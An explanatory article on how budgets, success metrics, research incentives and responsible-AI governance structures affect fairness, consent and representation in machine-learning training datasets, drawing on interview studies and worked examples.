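# How organisations and governance shape fairness, representation and consent in machine-learning training data

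## The decisions behind a training dataset and who makes them

Training data is the text, images, recordings or other examples from which a machine-learning model learns. A program works through the examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. The people who assemble a dataset decide whose speech, faces and writing to include, which categories describe those people, whether to ask for their consent, and who labels the data and for what pay. These are equity-related decisions because they affect which groups are represented and how fairly the people in the data and the workers who label it are treated. Many of these decisions seem routine at the time, such as setting a delivery date or adding a column to a spreadsheet, and the people who make them work within budgets, contracts and laws set by others.

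Most of the data behind a chatbot is plain text. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of web pages, books and code. Labelled datasets are smaller and put together more deliberately. Each example pairs an input with an answer that a person supplied, such as a recording with its transcript, a chest scan with a diagnosis, or a question with a well-written reply. Speech and image recognition were developed with this kind of data, and language-model builders use it for fine-tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also collect preference judgements, in which a worker reads two replies from the model and picks the better one. Engineers use many of these choices to train the model to produce replies people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

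The equity questions depend on the type of training data. Nobody can contact every author of a few billion web pages to ask for consent. Workers who compare pairs of replies, however, have a wage, a set of instructions and their own sense of what a good reply sounds like, and an organisation can negotiate these with them or neglect them.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (words or parts of words) and more than a billion images. The company's crawler, a program that copies web pages, collected some of this between March 2024 and July 2026. Other parts came from public collections such as Common Crawl, licensed and other private datasets, printed texts that the company acquired, users who sent feedback or allowed training on their chats, and AI models that generated material for the purpose. Anthropic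 also engages workers through data work platforms to make preference judgements, according to its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), and sets standards for their wellbeing in procurement contracts. These documents show what kinds of source Anthropic used, but the company discloses only that the private datasets cover "diverse domains and content types", which leaves open who appears in them and on what terms.

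### From the first budget to maintenance

Anyone who specifies, collects, labels, filters or maintains training data is a dataset builder, whatever their job title. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues at Google proposed in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) that builders work in stages, as careful software engineers do. The stages are requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance, and each would produce a document and have a named owner. They drew the stages as a cycle because a failed test sends people back to the design.

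Commercial projects add a purchase in the middle. The client, the organisation that orders the data work, writes the instructions. A vendor recruits and manages the data workers, who collect or label data for pay. Some companies also have a responsible AI team, staff whose job is to find and reduce harms from the company's systems, including unfair treatment of groups. A typical division of labour looks like this:

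| Step | Main choices | Who usually makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and budget | What the system is for, which groups it must serve, how much money and time the data may take | Product manager and whoever funds the work |
| Design | New or existing data, which categories, how many people from each group | Engineers and researchers, sometimes with a domain expert |
| Collection | Whether to scrape, license or record; what a consent form covers | Engineers, with lawyers able to rule a source out |
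| Contracting | Which vendor, at what price, under what working conditions | Purchasing staff and the vendor |
| Labelling | Instructions, choice of workers, the label on each item | The client, the vendor and the data worker, in that order |
| Testing | Whether the data is good enough, and for whom | Engineers and data scientists, and a responsible AI team where one exists |
| Use and release | Whether a model may learn from the data; who else may have it | Product manager, engineers and lawyers |
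| Maintenance | Fixing errors, honouring withdrawals, retiring the dataset | A maintainer, if somebody pays for one |

Job titles are only a rough guide to who makes decisions about training data. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, went through Google's organisation charts and then interviewed ten people who worked on language-model data. The work was spread across engineers, research scientists, product managers and product counsel (lawyers who advise on a product), and it included deciding whether a model should learn from a given dataset at all. But one interviewee, who built pipelines, described subsets that various teams add to the mix and that "nobody really reviews".

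*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports the same complaint, based on interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Teams are responsible for a source, a model or a check, but hardly anyone is responsible for the chain that connects them. A defect can therefore pass through several stages that each look correct. Both studies found this gap at the handover between teams, but they don't amount to a trend, because most of the 2026 interviewees worked on vehicles and other safety-critical systems. The 2026 study also found that in language-model work, data now has to meet legal conditions before it is admitted. One participant's organisation accepts only data with a permissive licence or an explicit contract.

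The order of the steps matters because early choices limit later ones. If the recruitment form doesn't ask speakers for demographic data, such as their age, nobody can test afterwards whether the system makes more errors with older speakers than with younger ones. If the consent form covers only research, a lawyer cannot approve a commercial release three years later without asking the speakers for new consent. A purchasing officer who agrees a low price per label also partly decides how long a worker can spend on each one.

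The people whose data is used have very little say in these decisions. A speaker who is paid to record sentences can refuse, but people usually never learn that a crawler has copied their forum posts. Anthropic has its crawler follow the instructions in a site's "robots.txt" file where appropriate, but the site's operator writes that file, and the person who wrote the posts may have no say in it.

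### Composition, process and release

A dataset can treat people fairly at one of these steps and badly at another. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness as a goal. They let the interviewees define fairness for themselves and identified three dimensions of it in their answers. Composition concerns whether the dataset includes a varied range of people. Process concerns how everyone involved is treated, including consent, pay for data subjects and workers, and credit for those who build the dataset. Release concerns the terms on which others can get the data and how openly its makers describe it.

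Speech recognition for people with dysarthria raises questions of fairness in composition, process and release. Dysarthria is a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech slurred or slow, and systems trained on typical voices tend to recognise it poorly. Fairness in composition therefore calls for more dysarthric voices in the training data. *CANDOR* (Muller and Ortiz Barrañón, 2026) describes a multilingual research corpus assembled from 61 existing collections, 31 of which contain dysarthric speech. On process, the researchers acknowledge that they hold consent records for individual participants in only a small subset of the collections, and they don't claim to have established consent for every speaker. The clinics that made the original recordings may well have obtained consent, but the researchers who combined the collections don't have those records. Release is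 also restricted because 19 of the 31 collections prohibit redistribution, so nobody can publish the whole corpus as a single download.

Fixing any one dimension damages another. If Muller and Ortiz Barrañón dropped every collection for which they lack consent records, they would have far fewer voices. Publishing everything would break the terms under which they obtained the data. Keeping to those terms may protect patients whose voices could identify them, but the next team to build a recogniser for dysarthric speakers will have to negotiate for much of the data again.

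Teams that recruit their own speakers avoid the missing paperwork, but they still face a conflict between releasing data openly and letting speakers withdraw. The speakers in *Saar-Voice* (2026), a corpus of German dialect from the Saarland, were unpaid. They may withdraw their consent at any time, and the university keeps the recordings on its own secure servers. For *Almieyar* (2026), a test set of Arabic dialects, the team paid coordinators from each dialect community and wrote the consent forms in the speaker's own dialect, with someone to read them aloud where literacy was uneven. Speakers can withdraw only until publication. Some limit of this kind is hard to avoid under a permissive licence, because nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded.

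*The Thiomi Dataset* (2026) covers nine African languages. Its contributors earn at least the prevailing local rate, and anyone may use it, including companies. It does well on all three dimensions by the standards of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees, but its makers warn that speech recognition could be used for surveillance of people who speak minority languages. A speaker with reason to fear a government might prefer that no recogniser for the language existed. Open release may therefore not always be fair, although many of the interviewees treated the two as more or less the same. The fairness of a release is better judged by its terms, which may sometimes have to be restrictive.

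Outsiders can check a dataset's composition most easily, by counting speakers, if its makers recorded the relevant traits. The process behind a dataset is harder to check. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026), an audit of speech corpora, found that the makers of only three of the datasets publicly disclosed an ethics or institutional review before collection. Others may have held a review without mentioning it, but readers cannot tell from the documentation.

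### Five levels of constraint

Builders who want all three kinds of fairness still fall short. Zhao and colleagues sort the reasons their interviewees gave into five nested levels, based on Urie Bronfenbrenner's ecological model of human development, which places a person within successively wider surroundings that affect one another.

The innermost level is the individual, whose background and social position affect what they notice and how they classify it, an influence called positionality. The next level is the discipline, chiefly machine-learning research, which tends to reward new models over careful datasets. The third is the organisation, a company or university, which supplies or withholds money and time and may talk about fairness mostly for show. The fourth is regulation, where laws differ between countries and many dataset builders feel ill-equipped to interpret them. The outermost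 level is society and politics. People disagree about what fairness means, its meaning shifts over time, and a few rich institutions have more power to define it than the people in the data.

Suppose a speech dataset contains almost nobody over seventy. Perhaps its designers were all under forty and didn't notice the gap. Perhaps they noticed, but expected reviewers to care only about the overall error rate, or had a deadline that ruled out visits to care homes. A lawyer may have advised against recording anyone whose capacity to consent was in doubt. The team may also have recruited online, where fewer old people spend time. These explanations can all be true at once, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, a bigger budget would pay for visits to care homes, but it wouldn't help if the designers never thought of making them.

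The model is useful for keeping people from settling on one explanation, usually the personal one, when several apply. However, it sorts explanations by level without weighting them, so a manager cannot use it to identify the main constraint in a given project. Zhao and colleagues favour change from the top down, through laws, funders and professional norms, because they think it would reach more projects than appeals to individual conscience. Their view is reasonable, but it remains a judgement because the study did not compare projects with and without such support.

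### How far the interviews reach

Zhao and colleagues held their 30 interviews between November 2023 and March 2024, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes. They approached 204 people, starting with people who had created public datasets and then using social media, mailing lists and introductions from earlier participants. Ninety-five did not reply, 51 declined and 28 did not qualify. Of the 30 who took part, 23 worked at universities and four in industry, and 13 were graduate students. Nineteen were in Northern America and eight in Europe, with one each in Latin America and the Caribbean, Western Africa and Southern Asia.

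Sony funded the study, and several of its authors worked at Sony AI. To protect the participants, only team members from Arizona State University recruited and interviewed them, and the rest of the team saw transcripts with names, institutions and dataset names removed. This should have made it easier for participants to speak freely about companies. The sample is a bigger worry than the funding. Everyone in it had already tried to build a fair dataset, so the study provides little evidence about builders who never considered fairness. Its findings at the organisation level also come mostly from people in universities, where there may be no product manager, purchasing department or launch date.

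*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest source on industry. It reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025, on all kinds of responsible AI work, including work on datasets. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, while 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and two ran controlled experiments. Nine included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues put the share of studies with American participants at about 80% in one passage and 38% in another, so the exact balance is unclear, but the studies clearly lean towards Western countries.

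Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had earlier published studies that met the review's criteria, so they were partly summarising their own field's habits. They acknowledge that few of the studies deal with generative AI, the technology that made preference judgements a large business. They also acknowledge that researchers have concentrated on engineers, user researchers and responsible AI specialists, and have paid much less attention to product managers, lawyers and procurement staff. That gap matters for dataset projects because these people control the budget, can veto sources and manage the vendor's contract.

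Interviews are good evidence of how people experience a constraint. An engineer who describes dropping a language because no data existed for it shows that this happens, and can explain what the alternatives were, who objected and why the objection failed. Counting what is in the finished dataset would not reveal any of this. When people in different companies and countries give similar accounts, it is hard to dismiss the constraint as one person's grievance.

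Interviews like these don't establish how common the constraint is. Researchers choose interviewees for what they know, ask them for introductions, and stop when new conversations no longer bring up new themes. Thirty people chosen this way can supply a nearly complete list of problems and still be a poor guide to how often each occurs. Combining studies doesn't solve this. Deng and colleagues report that more than 120 of the 161 papers mention companies giving responsible AI work a lower priority than other development. But that figure counts papers, many of which drew on the same sorts of people in the same countries. Gopinath and colleagues likewise note that their own tallies of quotations show the evidence behind a theme, not how frequent it is.

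Interviews also cannot show what would happen if a constraint were removed. A builder who blames the budget may be right, but with twice the money the same team might buy twice as many recordings of the same kind of speaker, because its success is measured by volume. To find out, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar teams with different budgets, or study a team before and after a change, and they have hardly begun to do either.

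Some questions can be settled with documents but not from people's memories. Anyone with access to the 31 licences in CANDOR can repeat the count of 19 prohibitions and get the same answer. Contracts between clients and vendors would be as useful for checking pay and working conditions, but even clients may not see the figures. One of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees believed the workers' pay was fair but could not get the exact numbers because they were confidential.

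## Setting the budget, the deadline and the measure of success

Before anyone collects or labels data, a product manager and whoever funds the work set a budget for the data, a deadline and a numerical measure of success. A common measure is overall error, the share of all test cases that the model gets wrong. Each group of people counts in proportion to its size, so overall error is less neutral than it sounds. This weighting affects which data a team has reason to buy.

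### What a team gains from each group's data

Overall error is a weighted sum. Multiply each group's share of the users by the error rate for that group, then add up the results:

overall error = (share of group 1 × error of group 1) + (share of group 2 × error of group 2) + …

If a group makes up 1% of users, lowering its error by ten percentage points lowers overall error by a tenth of a point.

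Suppose a company has built a speech recogniser. Group A makes up 99% of its users, and the recogniser gets 10% of their requests wrong. Group B makes up the other 1%, and it gets 35% of theirs wrong. The team can afford one more round of data collection. If it records people from group B, their error rate falls to 15%. If it spends the same money on general recordings, nearly all of them from group A, group A's error rate falls to 9.5% and group B's stays the same.

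| Invented example | Error, group A | Error, group B | Overall error | Plain mean of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before spending | 10% | 35% | 10.25% | 22.5% |
| Money goes to group B's data | 10% | 15% | 10.05% | 12.5% |
| Money goes to general data | 9.5% | 35% | about 9.76% | 22.25% |

Recording group B cuts the group's error by more than half but lowers overall error by only 0.2 points. The general recordings spare people in group A one error in every 200 requests and lower overall error by about 0.5 points. A team judged on the average will therefore buy the general recordings, even if nobody on it dislikes group B or knows that the group exists. The team would make the same choice even if new data could remove all of group B's errors, because that would lower overall error by just 0.35 points.

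A manager who simply wants fewer errors has a reason to judge by the average and pick the general data, which would prevent 4,950 errors over a million requests, compared with only 2,000 for group B's data. But the average treats all errors as equally bad, and they probably aren't, because a person whose request fails one time in ten repeats it, while someone whose requests fail more than one time in three may well stop using the product.

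A launch criterion, a condition that a model must meet before release, can reverse the decision even with the same budget and people. Suppose the company rules that no group may have an error rate above 20%. The product can then launch only if the team chooses group B's data, because the general data leaves group B's error at 35%. Giving both groups equal weight, as in the last column of the table, also favours group B, but it still lets a team make up for a bad result in one group with a good result in the other. A limit for each group prevents that. However, it gives the team no reason to reduce B's error below 20%, and somebody has to justify choosing that figure.

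With the same two improvements in error, a team judged on the average would prefer group B's data if B made up more than about 2.4% of users. Returns also shrink as a dataset grows. After years of general recordings, another batch might lower A's error by only a tenth of a point, and then buying B's data would lower the average more even if B made up only 1% of users. So an average target may only delay spending on a small group. But recordings from a small, scattered group usually cost more each, which favours spending on the larger group. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) treats how to divide a fixed budget among such sources as a mathematical problem.

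Checking a limit for each group also costs money. A random test sample of 1,000 users would include about ten people from group B. If each made one request and the true error rate was still 35%, the model would have roughly a one-in-four chance of making two errors or fewer and passing the 20% limit by luck. With 200 people from group B this would almost never happen, but a random sample would need 20,000 users to include that many. The team has to recruit people from group B separately, so the first budget should include money for testing.

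Outsiders can learn very little about group B from an overall error rate. If group B makes up 1% of the test and group A's error is 10%, the overall error must lie between 9.9% and 10.9%, whether the recogniser always works for group B or never does. Outsiders should look for error rates by group and the number of people tested in each. They should also check when the company set its limit, because a team that has already seen the results can choose a limit that its model meets.

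### How often teams write fairness into their targets

Few practitioners who have described their work to researchers had such a limit. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people about AI projects in 23 countries. Three described quantifying fairness concerns or writing them into project documents. One of the three worked on a team that discussed fairness at planning meetings and broke down its results by gender, age and region. Ten of the 26 said their organisations kept no official record of fairness requirements. These counts cover only what people brought up in the interviews.

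A minority of the interviewees equated fairness with overall accuracy. One said of a Covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". By that standard, the invented recogniser would count as fair to group B, because it handles almost 90% of requests correctly. Another interviewee had too few customers with incomes above 10 million dollars to model them and treated them as outliers, a routine step that would also remove speakers of a rare dialect.

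Boufaied and colleagues report that fairness often, but not always, came second to model performance, deadlines and missing features. One participant's project had too few images of women and of people with dark skin, so the organisation had its own team create and label more.

### Money and time

Dataset builders told Zhao and colleagues that fair data is expensive. One said that with money you can have data of very high quality. Another found it hard to persuade anyone to spend thousands on a dataset of recordings. A third wanted images from underrepresented countries, which they said might mean giving people smartphones and employing more staff on the ground. A fourth said that scraping the web is probably the most efficient way to build a dataset, whereas collecting diverse data ethically is "really hard and really expensive".

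These costs explain why a target for volume has much the same effect as a target for average error. A program can copy another million web pages for very little money, but recording another hundred speakers of a minority dialect requires a recruiter who knows the community, a consent form the speakers can read and payment for their time. If the team has promised a set number of hours of speech for a fixed sum, each of those speakers makes the promise harder to keep.

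A large budget doesn't guarantee that a project can find qualified labellers. One interviewee had trouble finding medical experts to label radiology images, even at $75 or $100 an hour. Some costs also continue after the project ends. The same person said that no university or company wants to pay millions more every year to maintain a dataset, which is a reason to settle who will pay for upkeep before collection starts.

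Some of the pressure comes from clients. One builder described "fighting" clients who saw no business reason to care how well a model worked for populations with very little data. The builder said their attitude was that 99% of customers would be fine, so why care about "that last 1%"? These figures are almost the same as those in the invented example, but Zhao and colleagues did not interview the clients, so this is one builder's account of what they think.

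Deadlines also make small communities more likely to be left out of a dataset. General data arrives quickly, while a team that needs a small community's trust may spend months on introductions before the first recording. When the delivery date comes, the unfinished part is likely to be the data that was hardest to collect, and a manager who is already late will be tempted to drop it.

Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention responsible AI work losing out to other development, a complaint that appears throughout the literature from 2019 to 2025. The people who check for unfair treatment often have to work within schedules and budgets that model developers or product teams set. In two of the reviewed studies, Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025), practitioners said they had time for only a superficial bias check when they could have done a deeper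 one. In other studies, teams wanted outside experts to help evaluate a model but had neither the money nor a schedule that suited the experts. Leaders commonly push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

The shortage also affects who does the work. According to Deng and colleagues, some practitioners said many of their colleagues avoid responsible AI and choose projects with better resources. But companies have created more dedicated posts, and some now count good documentation of how a model performs towards an employee's performance targets, which gives employees more to gain from doing the work. Little of this evidence concerns data budgets. It is reasonable to expect the same managers to treat data in the same way, but the review doesn't establish that they do.

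### A survey of people who work with language data

*Advancing Data Equity* (Cunningham, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2023 survey of 47 people in the United States who worked on text or speech datasets, including engineers, researchers and annotators. Their average age was 29, and about half described their expertise as intermediate. In March 2024, five of them joined a 90-minute online discussion of the results.

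Many of the 47 respondents valued representation but had no part in bringing it about. Thirty-six had collected or labelled data for training a model, and 20 had organised labelling projects. Only 11 (23.4%) had experience of mitigating bias in training sets, the lowest figure for any listed activity. When asked how they strove for diverse representation in their datasets, nine described what they did, while 28 others indicated that the question didn't apply to their role or that diversity was not a considerable factor. Yet 36 rated it important or very important for data science teams to build systems that represent users' experiences accurately. One respondent, asked about involving people from different communities, explained that the data had usually been collected already.

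In the focus group, a language engineer who had spent about two years as an annotator said that speed mattered much more than quality because the team had deadlines to meet. The engineer also pointed out that finding a bias can be expensive, since the company then has to pay to fix it and may suffer damage to its reputation. This gives people a reason not to look for bias. Someone in the group mentioned short contracts that "don't meet basic needs", and Cunningham and colleagues infer that temporary workers have little stability or incentive to take on a problem as complicated as bias. One participant said that when collecting data, a company will first look at how to produce "the most data for the least cost" and consider diversity afterwards.

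Taken together, the two halves of the study offer only thin evidence that employers' priorities explain why so few respondents had worked on bias. That explanation rests largely on five people, including two academic researchers and an economic planner. Cunningham and colleagues picked the five from 35 volunteers, partly for their evident interest in the topic, and say that a deeper analysis of organisational structures was beyond the study's scope.

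The survey also fits poorly with the engineer's account of speed, which suggests that others had different experiences. Asked how projects measure an annotator's performance, 32 respondents chose quality, 26 accuracy and 15 speed. Employers may, however, say that they measure quality and still reward speed when a deadline approaches.

The researchers recruited partly through networks of people interested in AI fairness, and they acknowledge that such people may have been more inclined to respond. This probably raised the share with experience of reducing bias, so the true figure among all practitioners could be even lower than 23.4%. But the survey was also open to crowdworkers and annotators, who rarely decide what a dataset contains, so the low figure may partly reflect an ordinary division of labour. Even a random sample of 47 people would have a margin of error of about 12 points either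 way.

The paper is also inconsistent. The main text gives 23.4% for experience of reducing bias, but the question put to the focus group gave 6%, and Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the smaller number is a share of all the boxes ticked rather than of respondents. In the main text, 21 respondents mention difficulty in finding diverse data, but in the focus group's question, 21 actively look for it. The second version is hard to believe, because those 21 and the 28 who considered diversity inapplicable or unimportant add up to 49, and only 47 people took part.

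The survey is therefore good evidence that people can spend years on language data without working on bias, and it gives some plausible reasons. We do not know how much of the gap a longer deadline or a larger budget would close. The newer interviews by Boufaied and colleagues support the general picture that fairness comes second to deadlines and performance.

### Start-ups and large firms

Deng and colleagues conclude that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to support responsible AI work. Their main example is a 2021 finding by Crockett and colleagues that people in small businesses and start-ups understood why they should check their models for bias, but were under pressure to keep the company alive and had little time to do so. Large companies were more likely to have a dedicated team.

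Part of the difference comes from the number of people the data would serve. Suppose that recording enough speakers from a group that makes up 1% of users costs $60,000. A start-up with 10,000 users would spend $600 for each of the 100 people in that group, while a company with 100 million users would spend six cents for each of a million people. The start-up would find the purchase much harder to justify, even if both companies cared equally about the group.

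A large company may still not buy the data. Its dedicated team has to meet a launch date that somebody else has chosen, and one of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees, the builder who had argued with clients, thought that many big companies do responsible AI for marketing until "a new shiny thing" comes along. Small companies can also have an advantage unrelated to resources. If a start-up makes a speech recogniser for people with slurred speech, those people are its whole market, so the average error rate is the error rate for them. Deng and colleagues compared the support that practitioners receive, which doesn't show which kind of company ends up with the fairer dataset.

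### What researchers get credit for

At universities and in company research labs, success often means a published paper. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) examined 114 publications that introduced image or video datasets between 1994 and 2020. They selected 13 of the most heavily cited datasets and a random sample of 100 others, and recorded what the makers had written about each dataset.

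Of the 114 publications, 97 also presented a new algorithm. The main contribution was the dataset in 59 and a method or algorithm in 53. Only 15 publications dealt solely with the dataset. On average, about 41% of a paper's paragraphs described the data, but most papers were either almost entirely about the dataset or said very little about it.

Scheuerman and colleagues argue that computer vision researchers valued efficiency over care, and work on models over work on data. For example, one team stated that its labels had cost less than $250, and another that it had organised 11,193 family photos "with minimal manual labor". Of the 100 datasets that contained images of people, 41 came with information about who those people were, and the makers of five mentioned an ethics review. CAFE, a collection of photographs of children's facial expressions, was an exception. Its makers spent time on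 steps that do not improve an algorithm's score: they asked the parents for consent, went through an ethics review and placed the images in a university repository.

Researchers also gained little from maintaining a dataset after publishing the paper. Eighty of the datasets had been open to anyone without registration, but only 59 were still available to download at the time of the analysis.

These counts fit the view that data work earned less credit than model work, but they don't prove it. Scheuerman and colleagues go further and say that papers solely about datasets typically don't get published. Their sample can't show this because it includes only published papers. The 59 publications whose main contribution was a dataset even suggest that the field had some interest in data. A team that didn't mention ethics in a short paper may also still have thought about it. Scheuerman and colleagues,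 all three of whom worked at Google at the time, acknowledge that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently.

In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, created a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, partly to encourage this kind of work. The track doesn't seem to have ended complaints that such work is undervalued. When Zhao and colleagues interviewed people two to three years later, one participant still called data "a second-class citizen" in machine-learning research. Others complained that few conferences or journals prioritised datasets and that researchers lacked the time to find suitable people to label them.

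The preference for large datasets makes the problem worse. One interviewee doubted that anyone would train a model on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Recruiting people carefully is slow, and a doctoral student with a few years of funding is unlikely to produce a very large dataset that way. Such concerns led some of the builders to make smaller datasets for evaluating models. These can show that a model fails for a particular group, but a developer who wants to fix the failure still has to find or pay for training data.

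Many people believe that data work harms a researcher's chances of a job or promotion. This is quite plausible, but neither Scheuerman and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested it, as neither study followed anyone's career.

### The business case and its critics

Practitioners who want money for fairer data often argue that it will pay for itself. Deng and colleagues found that this is one of the main arguments people use to persuade their leaders to invest in responsible AI. People who make this argument say that responsible AI keeps customers' trust, protects the brand and lowers the risk of legal trouble. Zimmer and colleagues (2022) argued that companies should build its long-term financial value into their strategy. Customer demand provides a more immediate version of the argument. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining a model's decisions gained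 support once customers asked for it.

For training data, the best version of the argument is that average error counts only current users, and group B may make up just 1% of them because the product works so badly for that group. Suppose that B makes up 5% of the people who might buy the recogniser. If the company weights errors by possible customers instead of current ones, group B's data lowers overall error by one point and the general data lowers it by less than half a point. A manager who cares only about sales then has a reason to record group B. But the company has to find out how many people it is losing, and its usage records won't include them.

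Critics reply that the argument protects people only while they are profitable. The reasoning that favours a group with 5% of the market works against a group with 0.5%, or one whose members have little to spend. Metcalf and colleagues (2019) and Mittal and colleagues (2024) describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. Hadley and colleagues (2024) found that companies followed ethical practices selectively, when these suited their business. Many practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed similarly worried that arguments from profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

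The critics are right that the argument has limits, but it is still worth using where it works. If sales figures persuade a company to record group B, the people in group B get a better recogniser whatever the motive. But a team also needs other arguments, because some of the people a system affects will never be its customers. When a police force buys a face-recognition system, for example, the people whose faces it searches may have no say in the purchase. The makers of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of face images, warned that a group can be missing from the data developers use to test such systems and still be a frequent target of them. Scheuerman and colleagues found no other dataset in their sample whose makers linked demographic gaps in data to discrimination. A limit on the error rate for each group would cover these people regardless of revenue, provided somebody has the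 authority to delay the launch when a model exceeds it.

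## Deciding who is responsible for equity and what they can stop

Companies divide responsibility for equity, and the authority to delay a launch, in four main ways. A volunteer advocate has another job and raises equity problems out of personal conviction. A specialist inside the product team does the work officially and reports to the product manager. A central responsible AI team advises or reviews projects across the company. A release committee, with members from several departments such as engineering, law and policy, can block a dataset or a model.

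| Arrangement | Who pays | What earns promotion | When they see the data | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer advocate | The volunteer, in spare time or time taken from the main job | The main job; appraisals often leave out the equity work | Whenever their own work brings them into contact with it | No, but they can warn managers |
| Specialist in the product team | The product's budget | Results that the product manager values, often a launch on time | From the design stage, if the company hires them by then | Only with the product manager's support |
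| Central responsible AI team | A company-wide budget | Work that the team's own managers judge | Often at a review shortly before launch | Sometimes, though senior leaders may grant exemptions |
| Release committee | The members' own departments | The members' main jobs | At fixed checkpoints | Yes, unless an executive can overrule them |

The table describes typical cases, and many companies combine them. People who see the data early usually have little power to stop it. That power tends to belong to people who see it late. Suppose the recruitment plan for a speech dataset includes almost nobody over seventy. A specialist who reads the plan can ask for older speakers before recording starts, but the product manager can say no. A release committee can refuse the finished model, but by then fixing the gap would take months of new recordings, and the committee will be under pressure to accept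 a promise that the next version will be better.

### Volunteers in 2019

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All did some responsible AI work connected to products, and 21 were based in the United States. Fifteen had official roles in this work, and the other 11 volunteered outside their official jobs. Fourteen of the 26 worked alone.

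Volunteers sometimes achieved a lot. In several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models headed for deployment. But some volunteers risked their careers, because managers mostly judged people on work that brought in revenue. One interviewee said many struggled to fit their volunteer work into their performance evaluations.

Whether colleagues listened to a volunteer depended partly on the volunteer's rank. Several interviewees thought their own seniority was why colleagues heard their concerns. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team noticed ethical problems but found that people weren't open to scrutiny and that "more senior people are making the decisions".

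Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some practitioners used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. The tactic probably works better for a product that visibly insults people than for a gap in a private training dataset, which journalists cannot inspect.

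Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed hoped that companies would one day require a responsible AI review before releasing any new feature. The researchers also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels to have a veto, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members. Nobody would be able to overrule a decision to stop.

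The groups had good reason to ask for a veto without appeal, since an executive who can cancel a veto can treat it as advice. But without an appeal, a mistaken refusal cannot be corrected, and refusing data can harm the people the refusal was meant to help. For example, if a committee rejects a collection of dysarthric speech because some consent records are missing, people trying to build a better speech recogniser for dysarthric speakers cannot use the recordings. It might work better to let a higher body reverse a refusal if it gives its reasons in writing.

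The general situation in 2019 may well have been worse than these interviews suggest, because the researchers spoke only to people who already did responsible AI work.

### Defined roles since 2023

Much of this work has since become a formal job. Deng and colleagues found that studies from before 2023 typically describe individual advocates who improvised, while newer ones describe responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some companies have set up steering committees or boards with members from several departments, and some check whether a system meets a risk threshold before deploying it. The performance targets that reward some staff for good documentation are part of the same change.

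People in the newer roles sometimes work with the data earlier. In several studies from 2024 and 2025, teams looked for bias in training data and considered the effects on marginalised groups while they were still defining the problem. However, most available tools evaluate a model's outputs, and few help practitioners check how workers label data. A specialist who relies on these tools often starts work after somebody else has finished the dataset.

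A title also doesn't give a person the means to do the job. Practitioners still describe responsible AI teams as badly understaffed, with insecure posts and too few designers and policy staff. Managers often reserve engineers for building the main model. People who stay in the work take on tasks beyond their formal roles, and many of the studies link this to burnout. Even in finance, human resources and healthcare, which are subject to legal scrutiny, studies found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it.

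The trend towards defined roles is credible, but it is based on studies published up to August 2025 and largely on what practitioners said about their own workplaces. Most of the studies also interviewed different people from those interviewed in earlier years. Researchers who recruit people with "responsible AI" in their job titles will find defined roles, and they could not have recruited that way before such titles existed. One study, Vaast (2025), avoids this problem by re-interviewing in 2023 the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020. They described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but the study doesn't show whether any of the practitioners could stop a launch.

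### Disability as another team's job

A large company can have specialists, central reviews and written rules and still leave a group of people out of ordinary data decisions. In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on generative AI at one multinational technology company, including data scientists, product managers, safety analysts and user-experience researchers. The paper does not name the company, but the six researchers who wrote it all worked there, and five give Google as their affiliation.

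The company had two sets of rules that could cover disability. Its accessibility guidelines set out detailed requirements, such as captions, for screens and apps, and each product team generally checked its own work against them. Its responsible AI guidelines were broader, and a central team usually carried out the review. Senior leaders had to approve exceptions to either set. A missing caption clearly fell under accessibility, but when an image model drew disabled people as angry old men in wheelchairs, staff often couldn't tell which process applied.

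The responsible AI reviews concentrated on race and gender, and sometimes on age and nationality. One safety analyst said that testers looked at gender, race and religion but "never focused on disability". A researcher who proposed adding disability to test plans said that partner teams usually ignored the suggestion or crossed it off, sometimes blaming a lack of resources. One team had tested its biometric system by gender, skin tone and age. When another analyst asked whether it had also tested people with disabilities or bodily differences, the team seemed confused.

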